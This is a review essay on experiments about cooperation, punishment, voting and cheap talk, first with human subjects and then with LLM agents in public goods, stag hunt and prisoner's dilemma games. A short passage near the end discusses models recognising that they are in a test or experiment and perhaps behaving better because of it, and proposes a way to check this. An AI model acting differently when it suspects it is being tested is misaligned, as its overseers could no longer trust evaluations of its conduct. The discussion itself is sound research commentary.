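Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, tested disapproval separately from fines. The voluntary contributions mechanism is an older name for the public goods game, and they used the same group size, tokens and returns as Fehr and Gächter. Students from business and economics courses at Purdue University in the United States and a university in Lyon, France, played ten rounds without points, ten with points, and ten more without. In one version, assigning points cost money and each point took away 10% of the target's earnings, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In the other, points were free and took nothing away. Players were told to use these points to "register" their approval or disapproval, with ten points for the strongest disapproval.

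Free points are close to a pure symbolic institution, so a selfish player should ignore them. They still worked at first. In the first five rounds with points, groups with free points contributed about as much as groups with fines. The fines then pulled ahead, and by the last round with points the difference was statistically significant. The table gives averages over ten rounds in fixed groups, out of a possible 20 tokens:

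| Study and kind of points | Without points | With points |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, points that take away money | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Masclet and colleagues, points that take away money | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Masclet and colleagues, points that only express disapproval | 6.6 | 9.0 |

The figures without points for Masclet and colleagues come from the first ten rounds. When the points were removed for the final ten rounds, contributions fell in all 23 groups, to similar levels whether the group had used fines or free points. But every group had points in the middle ten rounds, so a fresh start may account for some of the first increase. Disapproval also raised contributions less consistently. They rose between the first and middle ten rounds in 7 of the 11 groups with free points, compared with 10 of the 12 with fines.

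Free points seemed to raise contributions only when more than one player gave them. With fines, players who received even one point tended to contribute more in the next round. With free points, players increased their contributions on average only if they received more than 15 of the possible 30, which took at least two critics because each could give at most ten. Masclet and colleagues suggest that a person may have to see that several others share the complaint before it has any effect, while one determined punisher can discipline a group with fines. They call the link between points and later contributions a conjecture, because something else might have caused the change.

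Disapproval also worked better among people who would meet again. Masclet and colleagues ran three more sessions in which the computer formed new groups every round and the points were free. The average contribution with points was 5.0 tokens, against 9.0 in fixed groups. A player can use a rebuke to warn that he will contribute less next time, but only if the group stays together. Strangers' criticism still had some effect, since players who received more than 15 points tended to contribute more to their next group. Masclet and colleagues take this as evidence of a response that isn't strategic and suggest shame as a possible cause.

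Fines have drawbacks that disapproval doesn't. They lowered earnings at first, because both punishers and their targets lost money, and earnings took several rounds to catch up with those in the groups with free points. Some low contributors also fined high contributors, perhaps out of spite, and high contributors who received larger fines tended to contribute less afterwards. Masclet and colleagues found neither pattern with free points. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment by Nikiforakis in which letting players punish their punishers greatly reduced contributions and earnings. They also report that Noussair and Tucker (2005) found the best results when players could use both fines and disapproval.

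Under the same fines, subjects averaged 17.0 tokens in one study and 11.1 in the other. They came from different countries and courses, and the instructions described the points differently. Whether agents respond to fines "like humans" therefore depends on which subjects they are compared with. The pattern over time may be a better test than the average. If agents resemble these subjects, disapproval should become less effective relative to fines over the rounds, and disapproval from many critics should have more effect than disapproval from one.

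### Votes that bind, votes that don't, and weak laws

A vote can express a group's wishes before anyone goes against them. Kroll and colleagues tested whether this is enough to make people cooperate, using 140 students from St. Lawrence University in groups of five. Each player got 10 tokens a round, worth 6 cents each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. If all five contributed everything, each ended with 20 tokens. A player who withheld all 10 gained 6 tokens, or 36 cents, at the others' expense.

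Every group first played ten ordinary rounds, and contributions fell from about 46% of the tokens to about 27%. In the next ten rounds, some groups carried on as before. In the others, each player could propose an amount that everyone should contribute, and a proposal passed if at least three of the five voted for it. Kroll and colleagues varied what happened next:

- With a binding vote, the program made everyone pay the winning amount.
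- With a non-binding vote, players saw the result and then contributed whatever they liked.
- With a non-binding vote and punishment, players could also assign costly points, on the same terms as in Fehr and Gächter's game, but only to those who hadn't followed the majority's decision.

Under the binding vote, even a selfish player should vote for full contribution, because nobody can cheat on the result and the choice is between 20 tokens for everyone and 10. The non-binding vote leaves the temptation to withhold as strong as before. As theory predicts, voting soon became cheap talk, and contributions were not substantially higher than in groups that didn't vote. When players could punish those who ignored the vote, contributions rose significantly. Punishment used up some of the gains, but these groups still did better overall than those that voted without punishment.

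Players in this experiment could exchange only proposals and votes. They couldn't explain a proposal, promise to follow it or complain about cheating, so the failure of the non-binding vote doesn't show that an agreement reached through discussion would also fail. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments on weakly binding votes have had mixed results.

*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) compares mild laws, severe laws and no law in a public goods game. A mild law sets a penalty too small to make cheating unprofitable, such as a fine of 10 points for a free rider who gains 12. According to an earlier version of the paper, severe penalties almost completely prevented free riding. A mild law didn't make people comply when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance improved greatly when the players chose the law themselves.

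Their explanation is that a vote for the law leads people to expect others to cooperate. Conditional cooperators then have a reason to contribute, even though the penalty wouldn't deter them. This could also help explain why the result differs from that of Kroll and colleagues, whose participants could see others ignoring the votes round after round and had little reason to keep expecting cooperation. Even a mild law also imposes a small penalty on cheats, unlike a non-binding vote.

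But groups that vote for a law may contain more cooperative people to begin with. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) controlled for this. Its subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and voted on a change to the payoffs that would make cooperation easier to sustain. The computer then decided at random whether to use their votes or make the choice itself. The experiment could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and ended up with the same rule, some through the vote and others through the computer's choice. The change raised cooperation more when the subjects had chosen it democratically, so part of the vote's effect came from neither the incentives nor the kind of people who favoured them.

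An experimenter can make the same comparison with agents too, by giving two groups the same fine and telling one that its members voted for it and the other that the program imposed it. An agent that responds only to incentives should behave the same way in both groups.

*The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that legal penalties partly replaced the pressure that people would otherwise put on each other. Mild laws still left people better off, because they achieved more compliance at a lower cost.

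### Punishment and sacrifice as signals

In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, a fine cost both the target and the person who imposed it money, while free points cost neither of them anything. Fines may have worked better partly because they showed that the critic cared enough to pay. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the target's loss, because it had no points that cost the sender money but took nothing from the recipient.

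*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a later meta-analysis, combined 187 results and found a *d* of 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both worked better when they were costly to administer than when they were free, which offers some support for the idea that cost makes the message more believable. But experiments with costly incentives may differ from those with free ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

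Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand (2016), in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness*, tested whether punishing selfishness signals that the punisher can be trusted. In their experiments, a bystander could pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly towards another person. A further player then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander, who could return some of it or keep it all. People trusted bystanders who had punished more than those who hadn't, and the punishers did return more. When bystanders could also pay to help directly, they punished less, and punishing became a weaker signal than helping.

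In their model, punishment signals trustworthiness because it costs trustworthy people less, once its other benefits to them are counted. Spence explained education as a signal in the same way. People who punish can later recover the cost if they profit from being trusted. This could explain some punishment that looks pointless within a single game, though Fehr and Gächter's subjects were anonymous and so could not gain a reputation by punishing.

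The evidence for costly signals outside the laboratory is historical. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records of 83 religious and secular communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the sacrifices each commune required of its members, such as giving up certain foods, possessions or contact with outsiders. These requirements might keep out free riders, who would find them less worthwhile than committed members would. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but secular communes that did so did not.

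Members of the communes in the study gave up years of their lives, a larger stake than any laboratory could impose. But nobody assigned the demands at random, and communes may have been able to ask so much only because their members were already devoted. Costly signaling alone also doesn't explain why the same demands helped only religious groups. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that any sufficiently demanding ritual would make a group of agents cooperate.

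### What the subjects brought to the laboratory

The sums in these experiments were small. In the game by Masclet and colleagues, 30 tokens were worth a dollar at Purdue, so a player who contributed all 20 tokens gave up 40 cents in a round. Breaking a promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gained B $4. But people could spend this money after they left. (Whether people behave differently when the money is only hypothetical is a separate question, on which there is a large literature of its own.)

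Subjects also arrived with interests and habits that the experimenters had not given them. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and they suggest that people strongly dislike being the "sucker" who pays for everyone else. Many subjects had presumably kept promises, and lost friends over broken ones, before the experiment. Anonymity prevents a player's conduct from affecting his reputation outside the laboratory, but he keeps the habits he formed while protecting that reputation. Subjects may also know each other already. Fehr and Gächter recruited students by post because students who sign up in the same class are more likely to be acquainted.

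These differences affect even the results that don't depend on fines. Points that only expressed disapproval cost the target nothing, but students lost money if they responded by contributing more. A student who contributed 20 tokens after a rebuke went home with less money, so the increase in his contribution measures how much he would give up to avoid disapproval. An agent that contributes 20 tokens after the same rebuke gives up nothing it could have used elsewhere. It might obey a reprimand or a non-binding vote more readily than people do, because it loses nothing by obeying. It might also ignore both, because it feels no shame. Either way, the agent's contribution would be weaker evidence of commitment than the same contribution from the student.

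## Experiments that change what is at stake

Economists usually pay the people in their experiments according to how they play, so that a token is worth something to them. Yet raising the stakes seems to change people's behaviour less than this practice implies. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of the stakes affects how often people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but that such effects are usually modest and depend on the task and on whether the stakes are large relative to people's incomes. Comparisons between societies have given mixed results.

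A modest effect of stake size doesn't prove that experimenters could do without real money. Raising the cost of a generous contribution from 40 cents to $4 is different from raising it from nothing to 40 cents. When the pay is hypothetical, generosity costs nothing, so a player's choice may show how he would like to behave more than how he would behave with real money at stake.

Downes and colleagues argue that cooperation requires something at stake. They consider the objection that students free ride even over very small sums, and answer that the payment stands in for the wider interests people bring to the laboratory. If so, a larger number in the prompt won't give an agent a stake, but an experimenter can give it something to lose inside the simulation.

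### A reserve that can run out

Downes and colleagues tried this with the three versions of the shared store from the opening section. One left out the payoff, one stated it, and one gave each agent a reserve of 50 units that shrank by 20 every period unless the agent topped it up. Each version had 60 agents from each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro), for a total of 540 agents in groups of four. Each agent could request up to 36 units in each of the eight periods.

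After the last period, each surviving agent stated how much it would request if the other three took an average of 0 units, 4 units, and so on up to 36. Economists use the same kind of questionnaire to sort people into types. In the human data that Downes and colleagues use for comparison, half the subjects were conditional cooperators and 30% were free riders.

| | Claude | Llama | Nova |
|---|---|---|---|
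| Jump in requests in the last period, stated payoff | 17.7 units | 9.2 units | – |
| Jump in requests in the last period, persistent consequences | 6.0 units | 0.6 units | – |
| Planned requests when others take little, persistent compared with stated | no clear change | 12.1 units lower | 8.8 units lower |
| Agents that ran out of reserve, out of 60 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Free riders in any version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

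The jump is the difference between an agent's last request and its average request in the middle of the game. With stated payoffs, Claude and Llama agents held back for most of the game and took much more at the end, when the store no longer had to supply a later period. Downes and colleagues describe Claude as following a cooperative script until the reason for it expires. But a player with real interests would do the same, so the jump alone doesn't show that the agents lack interests.

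The smaller jump under persistent consequences is harder to explain. Downes and colleagues attribute it to the reserve, which still has to stay above zero in the last period. But a request for all 36 units would have kept it above zero too. Perhaps the agents had settled on a number that covered their costs and simply went on requesting it. (The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Their margins of error are also too narrow, because they ignore the resemblance between agents in the same group.)

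The questionnaires fit this explanation. With stated payoffs, Llama agents planned to take 30 units or more if the others took little, but with a reserve to maintain, they planned to take about 18. Nova agents with a reserve planned to take 16 to 18 almost regardless of what the others did. Both models' plans with a reserve were a little above 13.75, the average an agent needs to last all eight periods. Claude's plans hardly differed between the two versions.

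None of the 493 agents that completed the questionnaire planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did. With stated payoffs, between 92% and 100% of each model's agents planned to take less when the others took more. Downes and colleagues count this as the counterpart of conditional cooperation, but that seems wrong, because a conditional cooperator would take more when the others did, whereas these agents planned to compensate for what the others took. Only Nova under persistent consequences had a sizeable group that planned to match the others. This group made up 27% of its survivors, compared with 3% of its agents under stated payoffs. By this count, persistence made Nova's agents a little more like people, though there were still no free riders among them.

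Of the 180 agents with a reserve, 47 ran out, although they could have requested enough to avoid it. Their requests averaged between 11.7 and 13.4 units per period, depending on the model, while the other agents' requests averaged between 16.0 and 17.7. A Claude agent that requested 13.4 units every period would have 3.8 left after seven periods and would run out in the eighth. It would lose little, because there is no ninth period. The Nova agents that ran out mostly did so in periods five to seven, and so lost turns. Nova's requests rose during the game, but too late to prevent this.

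### A dilemma that existed only in the prompt

Downes and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their design. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty, and always restocked an empty store to 30 units, so the store could never collapse and no agent could affect another. An agent with a reserve could have taken 36 units in all eight periods and finished with 178 without harming anyone. Because there was no social dilemma, the agents had nobody to free ride on, and the absence of free riders is much less surprising than it looks.

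The agents followed the dilemma in the description and ignored the payoffs in the program, which Downes and colleagues still find suggestive. But the agents had mainly the description to go on, and a selfish person would probably have believed it too. The agents that ran out of reserve are better evidence, since the prompt showed each of them its shrinking balance every period. Even they could be compared to a person who makes sacrifices for a group he wrongly thinks is in danger.

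The persistent version also changed several things at once. It gave the agent a budget to work out, a running balance, a reminder of that balance each period, and the threat of removal. Agents may have planned to request 16 to 18 units because they were in some sense avoiding removal, or simply because the prompt contained a budgeting problem, which the model solved. Downes and colleagues propose a control that would separate these explanations, with the same arithmetic and display but no removal at zero. If agents in the control also settled on 16 to 18 units, the threat of removal would not explain their choice.

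The questionnaire data are also incomplete, because agents that ran out of reserve never filled the questionnaires in. The results for the persistent version therefore come from 133 survivors and leave out the agents that had held back the most.

### Why a predictor might not be a party

The experiment was a pilot for a broader argument, which starts from Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton observed that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. In chess, for instance, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves overtook programs that relied on rules of thumb. Downes and colleagues point out that both kinds of chess program were built to win. Social scientists who replaced their hand-built agents with language models changed the agents' aim as well as the method. Some of the old agents' crude rules gave them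 interests, while the new agents are trained to predict text.

Unlike a fisher, a model that predicts what the fisher will do gains and loses nothing from the catch. Text also leaves out much of what a player would need to learn. A report of a quarrel over water shows what people did and what followed, but usually not what would have followed if they had acted differently, and an incentive is the difference between those outcomes. Cooperation is a problem only for someone who could do better by acting against the group. Downes and colleagues conclude that a language model can describe this problem very well without facing it.

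They apply this to only part of social life. They think bargaining, punishment and the making of new norms require agents with interests. Conventions, rumours and changes in language spread largely through copying, which a predictor can do.

One objection is that companies also use reinforcement learning to turn language models into helpful assistants, which might give the models something to pursue. Downes and colleagues reply that such training may dispose a model to be a good assistant, but doesn't make it care what happens to a fisher whose role it is playing. They predict that agents will divide into free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers in the same proportions as humans only if their training includes the consequences of their own choices in games where their interests partly conflict. The pilot can't confirm this because none of its three models had such training.

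The argument is also hard to refute with the models that exist. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, free ride in public goods games. Downes and colleagues consider this consistent with their view, because reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs in its prompt. They also consider cooperation consistent with it, because human writing generally approves of cooperation. They do say it would count against their view if reasoning moved agents away from the stated incentives.

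### Other explanations for agents that all hold back

Sixty answers from one model to one prompt may be minor variations on the model's most likely answer. If so, agents with different backstories might include some free riders even if the stakes stayed the same. Downes and colleagues consider this the most plausible alternative to their explanation, but they didn't test it. They reply that it would explain why the agents give similar answers, but not why those answers favor cooperation.

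Small changes to a prompt can shift how much a model cooperates. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers varied the format of each agent's persona. Agents whose persona was written as a table cooperated least against each of four fixed strategies. Instructions in moral language produced more cooperation than standard game-theory wording. Han and colleagues gave each agent a single line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Except when the payoffs were tiny, this line changed the cooperation rate by 21 to 68 percentage points in four of their five models, though in two of those four the agents told they were selfish cooperated more. A group with varied personas would therefore probably behave less uniformly than the groups in the pilot. Another experiment would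 be needed to find out whether any of its members would free ride as consistently as some people do.

Training Llama-3-8B to follow instructions seems to have restrained a tendency to cooperate that was already there. Another common explanation, that models cooperate because companies train them to be agreeable, predicts instead that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, will cooperate less. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with the version its developer trained to follow instructions. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which word the model would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In the instruction-following version, the probability of "Cooperate" rather than "Defect" climbs to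 95% in the late layers before the last layer reduces it to 39%. In the base version, it reaches about 99% and stays high.

This is evidence against training models to be agreeable as the source of the tendency, but only in one small model and one game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have also since revised the procedure they used for the comparison, and the comparison measures a leaning inside the network rather than choices over a whole game.

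Their other experiments suggest that the words in the prompt triggered the cooperation. Three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds when they had to answer without reasoning. The prompt stated that both players defect in equilibrium, but removing this hint made little difference. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" and kept the structure of the game the same, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. In six randomly generated dilemmas with these neutral names, the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Renaming the actions should not affect a player who cares only about points. The experiment resembles the "swordfish" test for promises, and its outcome is more consistent with a model that continues familiar text than with one that weighs payoffs.

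However, models don't always cooperate, even under the familiar names. The same three models cooperated much less when they reasoned step by step first. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that eight recent models defected essentially every time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when the prompt told them to maximise their points and let them reason. Only GPT-4o, an older model, did not. Any cooperative tendency the recent models learned from human text was too weak to outweigh that prompt.

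The problem may also lie in the simulated worlds. Downes and colleagues attribute this view to Li and Tao, who expect better environments to produce more realistic behaviour. The pilot can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect it to fail in a world without a dilemma. A fairer test would limit requests to what the store contains and let the store collapse. If free riders then appeared among agents whose weights had not changed, Li and Tao would have a strong case.

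### The same game in different units

Multiplying payoffs by ten lets a student in an experiment earn ten times as much money, but for an agent whose points buy nothing, it only makes the numbers larger. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number also doesn't change the equilibria or best replies, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave as before.

Han and colleagues tested this with two copies of the same model, which played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation and had to keep their total penalty low. If both cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games with five models and prompts in five languages. The table shows the share of cooperative choices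 at the scales where each model cooperated least and most. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. GPT also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The average across all five models moved by only 15 points because some of these changes cancelled out.

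The largest changes came at the smallest scales, where the penalties are decimals such as 0.06. The models may therefore have reacted to how the numbers look rather than how large they are, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment can't distinguish the two. At the two smallest scales, Claude and Gemini agents cooperated more when their prompt called them selfish, while at the larger scales they cooperated more when it called them cooperative. This reversal is hard to explain by incentives.

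*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, used only three scales and older models. Its summary uses the term "incentive-sensitive cooperation", which overstates the result if changing the units alone produces the effect.

Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, found that multiplying payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Each of their agents read how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own (70%, for example) and then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the first nine models they tested defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, and full cooperation began somewhere between 60% and 80%.

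Kundu and colleagues explain the switch with a calculation. Suppose an agent treats the similarity score, *b*, as the chance that the other agent will make the same move, and otherwise expects the other to defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better once *b* is above 50%. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the comparison is between 20*b* and 10, and the threshold is still 50%.

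If each player receives 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 5*b* and the threshold falls to 20%. When Kundu and colleagues added such bonuses, three of the five models they tested reached almost full cooperation at similarities of only 10% to 30%. These models responded to changes in the relative payoffs but not in their overall size, as a player who wanted points would. This is some of the better evidence that stated payoffs can act as incentives for an agent and not only as cues.

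The two studies conflict less than they first appear to:

- Kundu and colleagues only made the payoffs larger, and kept them as whole numbers. Han and colleagues found their biggest effects among the decimals and no consistent pattern when they increased the payoffs from the ordinary scale.
- Grok, which changed the most in one study, took no part in the rescaling tests of the other.
- Kundu and colleagues took ten samples of each decision. An eight-point change like Claude's could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample.
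- Their models made one decision after step-by-step reasoning, with an instruction to maximise points. The agents of Han and colleagues played ten rounds of a crime story with a persona line in the prompt.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also doubled each payoff and added 1, so all the payoffs were still whole numbers. Two of their three larger models kept cooperating in every round, and the third cooperated in 89% of rounds.

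Besides cooperation, stakes can affect how consistent a model's choices are with one another. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured this consistency on an index where 1 means that some fixed set of preferences could explain all the choices. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered the index for a GPT model by only 0.004. Multiplying the imaginary stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 made a Qwen model substantially less consistent.

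### Agreement with no reward at all

The experiments with the lowest stakes give agents no payoff, even on paper. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", with equal numbers on each side. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree.

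In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For nearly all the models, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose "k":

P = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports "k" minus the share that supports "z", and tanh is an S-shaped function. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support "k", *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 then picks each opinion half the time. With a β of 1 it picks "k" about 60% of the time, and with a β of 3.75 about 82%. Each agent that joins the majority makes the next one more likely to join. The same formula describes how atoms align in a simple model of a magnet.

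A larger group needs a stronger force to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. The threshold is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the force also weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups can no longer agree beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

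The prompt called the other agents "your friends", which might encourage conformity. De Marzo and colleagues tried other wordings, including some that said "people" instead, and the most advanced models behaved almost the same. The names of the opinions mattered more. When the choice was between "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", and this preference could outweigh the majority's influence.

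Stakes are clearly unnecessary for this kind of agreement. But an agent loses nothing by supporting the majority and could not do better by refusing, so the experiment involves coordination without any temptation to cheat. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo similarly says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Downes and colleagues could accept all of this, since they expect predictors to be good at conventions.

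The tendency to copy the majority could still affect games that do have a temptation. In a public goods game, an agent that copies the majority would contribute when most others contribute and stop when they stop, so it would look just like a conditional cooperator even if it ignored the payoffs. But copying can't explain everything, because most of the agents that Downes and colleagues questioned planned to take less when the others took more.

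### Telling a model that the stakes are real

An experimenter who can't give an agent a real stake can still tell it that it has one. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos began every game with the words "You are a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs". Their three larger models cooperated in every round, even though the prompt also told them to maximise their own payoff. Since the phrase appeared in every version, the experiment can't show whether the word "real" had any effect.

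*Artificial Effort* (2026) varies whether a prompt offers a model money for each correct answer, though the model never receives any, and whether it asks the model to behave as a human would. Some prompts do both and some do neither. Testing these combinations is useful because a model that is imitating a person might respond to pay merely because people do. If an offer of money in a public goods game affected only the agents told to imitate people, it would be acting as a cue about the character they were playing. If it also affected the other agents, it would look more like an incentive, though they could still be imitating people without being asked.

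A model may also notice that it is in an experiment. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study, the small instruction-following Llama model cooperated only 2% of the time when the prompt named the game as the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task but kept the action names "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model cooperated 51% of the time on average, with wide variation between runs. They infer that it defected because it recognised the game rather than because it worked out the payoffs. The larger models always cooperated, with or without the name.

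Recognising a textbook game seems to have made the small model less cooperative, perhaps because textbooks give defection as the correct answer. Recognising the game is different from suspecting a test, but a model could easily do both, and one might expect the suspicion to make it behave better.

A direct test would keep the payoffs and the names of the actions fixed, and tell some agents that the situation is a simulation, others that it is a test, and others that the outcome will affect real people. It would also need to check whether the agents believed what they were told, for example by looking for doubts in their written reasoning. Otherwise, if all the agents behaved alike, nobody could tell whether real stakes made no difference to them or they hadn't believed the prompt.

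## Experiments that change what agents can say

Experimenters can also change the messages without changing the payoffs. If agents then cooperate more, there are three possible reasons. Listeners may have learned about plans they couldn't have guessed. The group may have used the messages to settle on one of several outcomes that everyone would stick to. Or the model may have cooperated because cooperation usually follows such words in human text. A listener that uses messages as information should stop believing a speaker who lies, but one that is following a pattern from human text may not.

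In an early experiment from 2024, Piatti and colleagues simulated a commons and found that agents who couldn't communicate overused the shared resource by 22%. Conversation evidently helped, but it's unclear which part of it mattered, because agents fishing a lake could use the monthly chat to propose a limit, announce a catch, complain about last month, or do the arithmetic for everyone. The arithmetic alone might matter, because a model that hasn't worked out that the lake supports a catch of 10 tons each could copy the figure from one that has. Later experiments used much shorter messages, whose effect is easier to interpret.

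### One word before a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou let each agent broadcast one word before a four-player stag hunt, in which the stag escapes unless all four hunt it. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The games lasted three rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou call them a pilot and don't say how many they ran.

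This looks like coordination. The game has two stable outcomes, no player gains by lying, and 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds contained the word "stag". Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, and Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the words not naming an action.

But the agents that could talk also received different instructions. They were told that the message should "help you coordinate with others", while the silent agents were asked to analyse "the risk of coordination failure". Some of the increase may come from this advice. A fairer control would give every agent the same instructions, have each one write a word, and deliver the words in only half of the groups.

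The pilot also assumed that speakers are honest and that everyone hears everyone. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, dropped both assumptions in five-round games. "Byzantine" refers to a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. With four ordinary agents, all four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one agent with a script that always said "stag" but hunted hare, which made it impossible for the group to succeed. The other three agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after the lie was revealed, and 38% in the last.

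In the first set of groups, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good in every game in which another player betrayed them, while Qwen did so in only 2 games out of 15 and Llama in 3 out of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, while those that didn't earned 0.45. Mixtral and DeepSeek used the messages as information and stopped relying on them when they proved false. Qwen's behaviour looks more like a response to a cue. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen wrote that one player had hunted hare every time, but that the friendly words might indicate "a growing trust among the players".

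These tendencies vary. GPT-4o switched permanently in every game with groups of four, but in fewer than half of the games with groups of five or six. In one set of groups, it hunted hare in the first round of 8 of 13 games, before anyone had lied. In one of those games, one reason it gave was that the players had capitalised "stag" differently.

El Mir and colleagues also restricted whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw everything and the other three saw only that agent's word. The table shows how often all four hunted the stag, with no scripted liar present:

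| Words each agent could see | Prompt described who could see what | Prompt didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except for the centre itself (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing words did little harm by themselves, and that cooperation collapsed because agents started to worry about what the hidden players intended. The wording of the prompts could also explain the collapse. The prompts that described the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players, so an agent that saw one other word might have thought it was in a two-player game. The first row shows that wording can have a large effect, because groups succeeded 30 percentage points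 less often when the prompt discussed visibility, even though every agent saw all the words in both versions.

### What it means for messages to stabilise play

A group's average cooperation rate can hide what its members are doing. Lorè and colleagues measured instead how often an agent changed its own action from one round to the next. An agent that plays ten rounds has nine opportunities to switch, so the two measures can come apart:

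| Ten rounds (C = cooperate, D = defect) | Cooperation | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C C C C C | 100% | 0% |
| D D D D D D D D D D | 0% | 0% |
| C D C D C D C D C D | 50% | 100% |
| C C C C C D D D D D | 50% | 11% |

Messages stabilise play if they reduce switching. In this experiment they also raised cooperation, as an earlier section described, so steadier play mostly meant steadier cooperation rather than everyone defecting in every round.

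Lorè and colleagues tested four small models in four games under six framings: neutral, business, environmental, social, team and international relations. For each combination, they ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without. Each agent wrote a one-sentence message before seeing the other's, and neither knew how many rounds there would be. On average, switching fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations, 71 became more stable with messages, 20 showed no clear change, and 5, all with the social or team framing, became less stable.

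The switching rate without messages, 63.8%, is strangely high. An agent that cooperated with a fixed probability *p*, independently each round, would switch with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half. The higher rate therefore requires systematic alternation, the habit already mentioned in two of the models. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents switched at every opportunity. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but only by 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon, so most of the average effect comes from the two models that alternated. Their alternation may just be a tendency to avoid repeating their last answer, which Lorè and colleagues consider possible but didn't test.

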